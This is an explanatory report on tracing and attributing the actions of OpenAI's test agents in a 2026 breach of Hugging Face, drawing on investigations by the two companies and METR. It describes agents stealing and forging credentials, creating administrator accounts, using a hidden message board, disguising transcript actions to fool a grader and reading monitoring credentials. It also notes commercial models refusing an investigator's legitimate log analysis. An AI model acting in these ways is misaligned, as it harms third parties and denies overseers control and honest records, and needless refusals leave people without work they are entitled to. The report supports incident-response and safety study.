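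- Hugging Face's own service credentials. Agents took these from machines they had broken into, and used them to get administrator access.
- Forged tokens and new accounts. Agents stole the key that the package store used to sign its tokens, then issued themselves administrator tokens. OpenAI's staff later removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

Only the shared login was an inherited permission. The others were escalated, and nobody had authorised them.

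The owner of a credential is usually the person who delegated its use, but this isn't true when an agent uses a leaked token. If Hugging Face's log listed a user whose token had leaked, the entry would correctly identify the token's owner. However, an investigator who read it as `user > agent` would blame someone who had delegated nothing. The actual chain began at OpenAI, which had launched the test.

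Permissions also passed between agents that had no direct contact. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to make a new administrator token. An investigator who examined only that test run could have seen the token appear without learning how the key was first stolen.

### Warnings that OpenAI traced correctly

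OpenAI had earlier chances to stop its agents. Since May, agents had been leaving notes for one another in the package store, which had gradually become a message board. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the board and getting internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.

On 26 June, agents used the shared login to gain administrator access to the store. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning on the research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the store as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

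The agents then used the store so heavily that it went out of service on 4 July. During the repair, staff found an unauthorised administrator account, nine days after agents had first gained administrator access. OpenAI took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the flaw. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure to notice and act on warnings. The alert of 27 June is the most instructive part for attribution, because staff quickly found the right test run. However, they had no rule for when such a finding should stop a test. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the agents' messages meant.

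The repair also removed the shared login from new test runs, but the agents soon built another message board. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which summarises a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, reports that they did so through an interface that required no login. Their access was therefore no longer tied to even a shared name.

### What Hugging Face could tell from its own records

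Hugging Face detected the attack itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorted the company's security alerts, and links between several alerts revealed the break-in. The company shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, so detection took about two days at most. The attack ran over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts to reach someone within minutes on any day.

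Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. Commercial models had at first refused the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator's question about attack commands from an attacker's, so the company switched to an open model on its own machines.

This analysis established what the attacker had done and which credentials it had touched. It also showed that the attacker was an automated system working from many short-lived environments. It did not reveal which model was behind the attack or who was running it. Hugging Face reported the case to the police.

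Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reproduces the summary of a later, more detailed timeline from Hugging Face, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Much of the evidence came from outside Hugging Face. The agents had taken over another company's test application and used it as their base, and Hugging Face recovered some of their logs from there while stopping the attack. It matched those logs to its own and decrypted most of the commands the agents had disguised.

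That was partly luck. If the agents had wiped their base, Hugging Face would have had to rely on its own logs, where the actions appeared under the names of its users and services.

The summary also calls the attacker "the agent", although hundreds of agents took part. Many of them worked through the same base with the same stolen credentials, which probably made it hard for the victim to tell them apart.

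### How the two companies connected their cases

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI had not yet connected the attack with its own tests.

OpenAI found the connection while investigating a separate problem. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool reported unusual calls from roles belonging to the package store. Staff traced the calls to ExploitGym runs. On 20 July they searched files that agents had stored with an outside provider and found Hugging Face credentials among them. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because the attacker had taken them.

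The network name of OpenAI's package store and the account at the outside provider also matched details Hugging Face had found in its investigation.

The stolen credentials are the strongest of the three matches, since few parties could have held the same ones at the same time. The account's password had leaked publicly before the agents found it, so anyone could have used that account. A network name in a log shows only that some traffic involved that machine. Together the three matches left little doubt about which company and test environment were involved, but they did not identify an agent.

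OpenAI therefore found the source nine days after the first theft of data on 11 July and four days after Hugging Face's announcement. It told Hugging Face the same day and made its first public statement on 21 July.

The published timelines differ slightly. According to The Decoder, Reuters found that the companies did not communicate until around 20 July, but OpenAI dates its first message to 17 July. Both could be right if Reuters meant contact about the cause of the attack.

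Legal responsibility was already partly settled at this point, because it concerns the company more than any single agent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive as believing that OpenAI had "no malicious intent". It was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its police complaint.

### Tracing actions within a group of agents

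Investigators needed OpenAI's internal records to find out which agents had done what. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three researchers did this. Two worked for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third came from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July.

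The researchers began with a copy of the message board. Agents had written their messages as the names of folders in the package store and split longer files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The researchers reassembled about 1.2 million entries into roughly 63,000 messages and 6,000 files.

They also had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions. For each message, they could look for the transcript in which an agent wrote it and those in which other agents read it. Linking transcripts this way produces a form of execution trace after the event.

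The agents' names were a poor guide to which run an agent came from, because agents chose the names themselves, often based on their assigned task. The agent that started the main message board called itself PHASEONE10841, and a later agent with the same task chose a similar name. METR's researchers at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of some joint project, and learned only on their third visit that it was part of an agent's name. A self-chosen name can help an investigator search, but the investigator needs the transcript to tie it to a particular run.

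To check whether their collection was complete, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. By the standard used earlier for planted actions, a sample of 100 supports a figure above 95% only if at least 99 of the messages could be traced to those agents. Because the transcripts also had gaps, the researchers estimated that they could see a little over 90% of the activity.

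### What "took part" means

METR counts about 1,200 agents that used the board, of which about 700 (58%) joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR also reports that over 90% of the agents on the board took part. Both figures can be correct if the higher one covers only agents active at the height of the attack, since many others had stopped before the attack began or had not yet started.

Each model's share also depends on which group is counted. The research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, but 1,074 (90%) of the 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI selected because the agent had used the board.

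### A chain of requests between agents

METR could follow some requests from one agent to another. On 9 July, PHASEONE10841 found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that looked useful and asked the board whether anyone had credentials. The next morning an agent called 38148c found working tokens and posted them. METR thinks a third agent, MARB051, had probably given 38148c the job, because 38148c reminded itself to report back to it. The chain would then be:

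`PHASEONE10841 > MARB051 (probable) > 38148c`

OpenAI's report lists the same discovery at 09:41 UTC, within about a minute of METR's time, but does not name the agent. The matching times are somewhat reassuring, though the two reports are not independent because OpenAI drew on METR's findings.

This chain shows who passed on the task, but no authority passed with it, because PHASEONE10841 had no right to Hugging Face's data. OpenAI had launched 38148c separately, with its own task. A log format with space for only one parent would record the test run that started 38148c and omit the agents that persuaded it to look for tokens.

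Such requests were common. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that led back to the second PHASEONE agent, though with a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. But that agent wasn't a main organiser of the attack on Hugging Face, so an investigator who blamed the busiest coordinator for every action would often be wrong.

Agents also treated one another's consent as permission. One used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. An AI system that METR used to review the case argued that the behaviour might be less worrying because the other agents had approved it. But those agents had no authority to approve changes to Hugging Face's code.

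### How far the transcripts can be trusted

The agents wrongly believed that a grader would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they looked for ways to change what the transcripts showed. According to METR, more than 90 transcripts (over 7%) contained at least one action that the agent had deliberately disguised as another. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot.

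OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless OpenAI means different logs or only changes made after an action was recorded.

An agent's transcript is weak evidence on its own, but much stronger when a system outside the agent's control recorded the same action. The package store kept the folder names that agents created, and Hugging Face's platform logged the requests it received. An agent that disguised a command in its transcript would still have left those traces.

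The message board was not fully protected either. By 19 July agents had administrator access to the machines that ran the package store. That day they also read 956 secrets from one of OpenAI's password stores, including credentials for the monitoring tool. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. METR saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw one succeed. It considers significant changes unlikely but cannot rule them out. A copy of the log that the agents couldn't reach would have shown whether they had changed any messages.

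The transcripts also lacked exact times. They gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR had to estimate the action times, and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

There was too much text for the researchers to read more than a small part of it, so they left most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents missed data, invented differences between datasets and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. METR found no sign that the agents had lied, but isn't confident it would have noticed. The figure of 700 is therefore a careful estimate that could change if someone classified the transcripts differently.

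Some security specialists doubt that a victim should spend its first days on such a reconstruction. A co-author of a post-mortem for the Cloud Security Alliance, writing for the training company SANS, warns that agents can unintentionally produce false evidence in bulk. The co-author recommends rebuilding systems from clean copies rather than trying to establish an attack path that may be partly imaginary. This is sensible advice for restoring service, and it conflicts with attribution only if the rebuild destroys evidence. OpenAI avoided that in early July by preserving the old store's data before bringing up a new one.

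Tracing the actions to the agents did not settle their motive, which remains in dispute. Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. METR, which could read their reasoning, concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigations to also examine whether particular training runs encouraged such behaviour, which could take weeks or months.

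### Time to discover, contain and notify

In the Hugging Face case, nearly all of the delay came before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. In another case, an agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026, and notification followed 84 days later, on 10 September. Those dates don't show how much of the delay passed before anyone noticed the access. The date of discovery is also needed, because slow discovery is a reason to improve the logs, while slow notification calls for a deadline.

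Monitoring can make containment fast. In test runs at the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, it led to containment within an hour. At OpenAI on 19 July, however, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests.

Quick containment does little to help outsiders, some of whom encountered false identities during the Institute's test runs. Even if the operator has traced its own agents well, anyone in that position will probably need the operator's records to find out who was behind the name.

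### The cases compared

The agents' activity in June and July makes three separate cases for attribution, with different permissions and different evidence.

| | Package store, from 26 June | Hugging Face, 11–13 July | OpenAI's own systems, 19 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions used | Inherited shared login, escalated to administrator | Leaked user tokens, then stolen service and administrator credentials | Administrator token forged with a key that earlier agents had stolen |
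| Detected by | OpenAI's monitoring | Hugging Face | OpenAI's monitoring |
| What identified the agents | Network scanning traced to a test run | Matching credentials, a network name and an outside account, then transcripts | Unusual calls by a role, matched to test runs |
| Time to identify them | One day for the test run, nine days for the administrator access | Nine days for the company, over six weeks for a published count of agents | Traced after a same-day alert |
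| What stayed unclear | How closely the agents were cooperating, until after the July attack | A small part of the agents' activity, and their exact motive | Whether agents altered any records |

OpenAI found its agents faster when they were active in its own systems, because it could look up which test run had used a machine or role. Hugging Face couldn't look this up. The clues it found, such as the network name of OpenAI's package store, helped confirm the source only after the two companies compared their findings.

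### The actions nobody traced

In every case in the table, someone identified the agents. When no one does, the incident is rarely reported as involving agents, so published reports make attribution look easier than it is.

The Hugging Face attack could easily have remained unsolved. Agents attacking OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert on 19 July, and OpenAI says that attack had no part in the chain of events that led to Hugging Face. Without this second attack, OpenAI might not have searched the files in which it found the stolen credentials. The best available account might then still be OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry dated 20 July in a public database of AI incidents, which attributes the breach to an autonomous agent and names no operator.

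Suppose agents attack ten companies. Six companies trace the attack, in nine days on average, and publish a report. The other four never find out who was responsible. The published reports would show a 100% success rate and an average delay of nine days, but the true success rate is 60%, and the nine-day average excludes the four cases that remain unsolved.

METR's investigation has the same bias. OpenAI chose most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the message board, and the researchers used messages from that board to check the collection. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board could be missing from both the transcripts and the messages. METR scanned the transcripts for other channels and found few signs of them, but most of those transcripts came from agents that used the board.

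Publication also depends on the company. OpenAI invited METR to investigate and gave it unusual access, but could remove non-public information from the report. METR admits that it weighed the risk of discouraging other companies from allowing such investigations, but it stands by its conclusions.

The traced cases were also unusually easy to notice. The agents took down a service, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and created dozens of accounts and storage areas. If a single agent had instead used one leaked token to export 412 payroll rows, it would have left one line in a log, under the name of a payroll officer who was entitled to make the export. The company would have had no reason to suspect an agent, and no count of incidents would have included the export.
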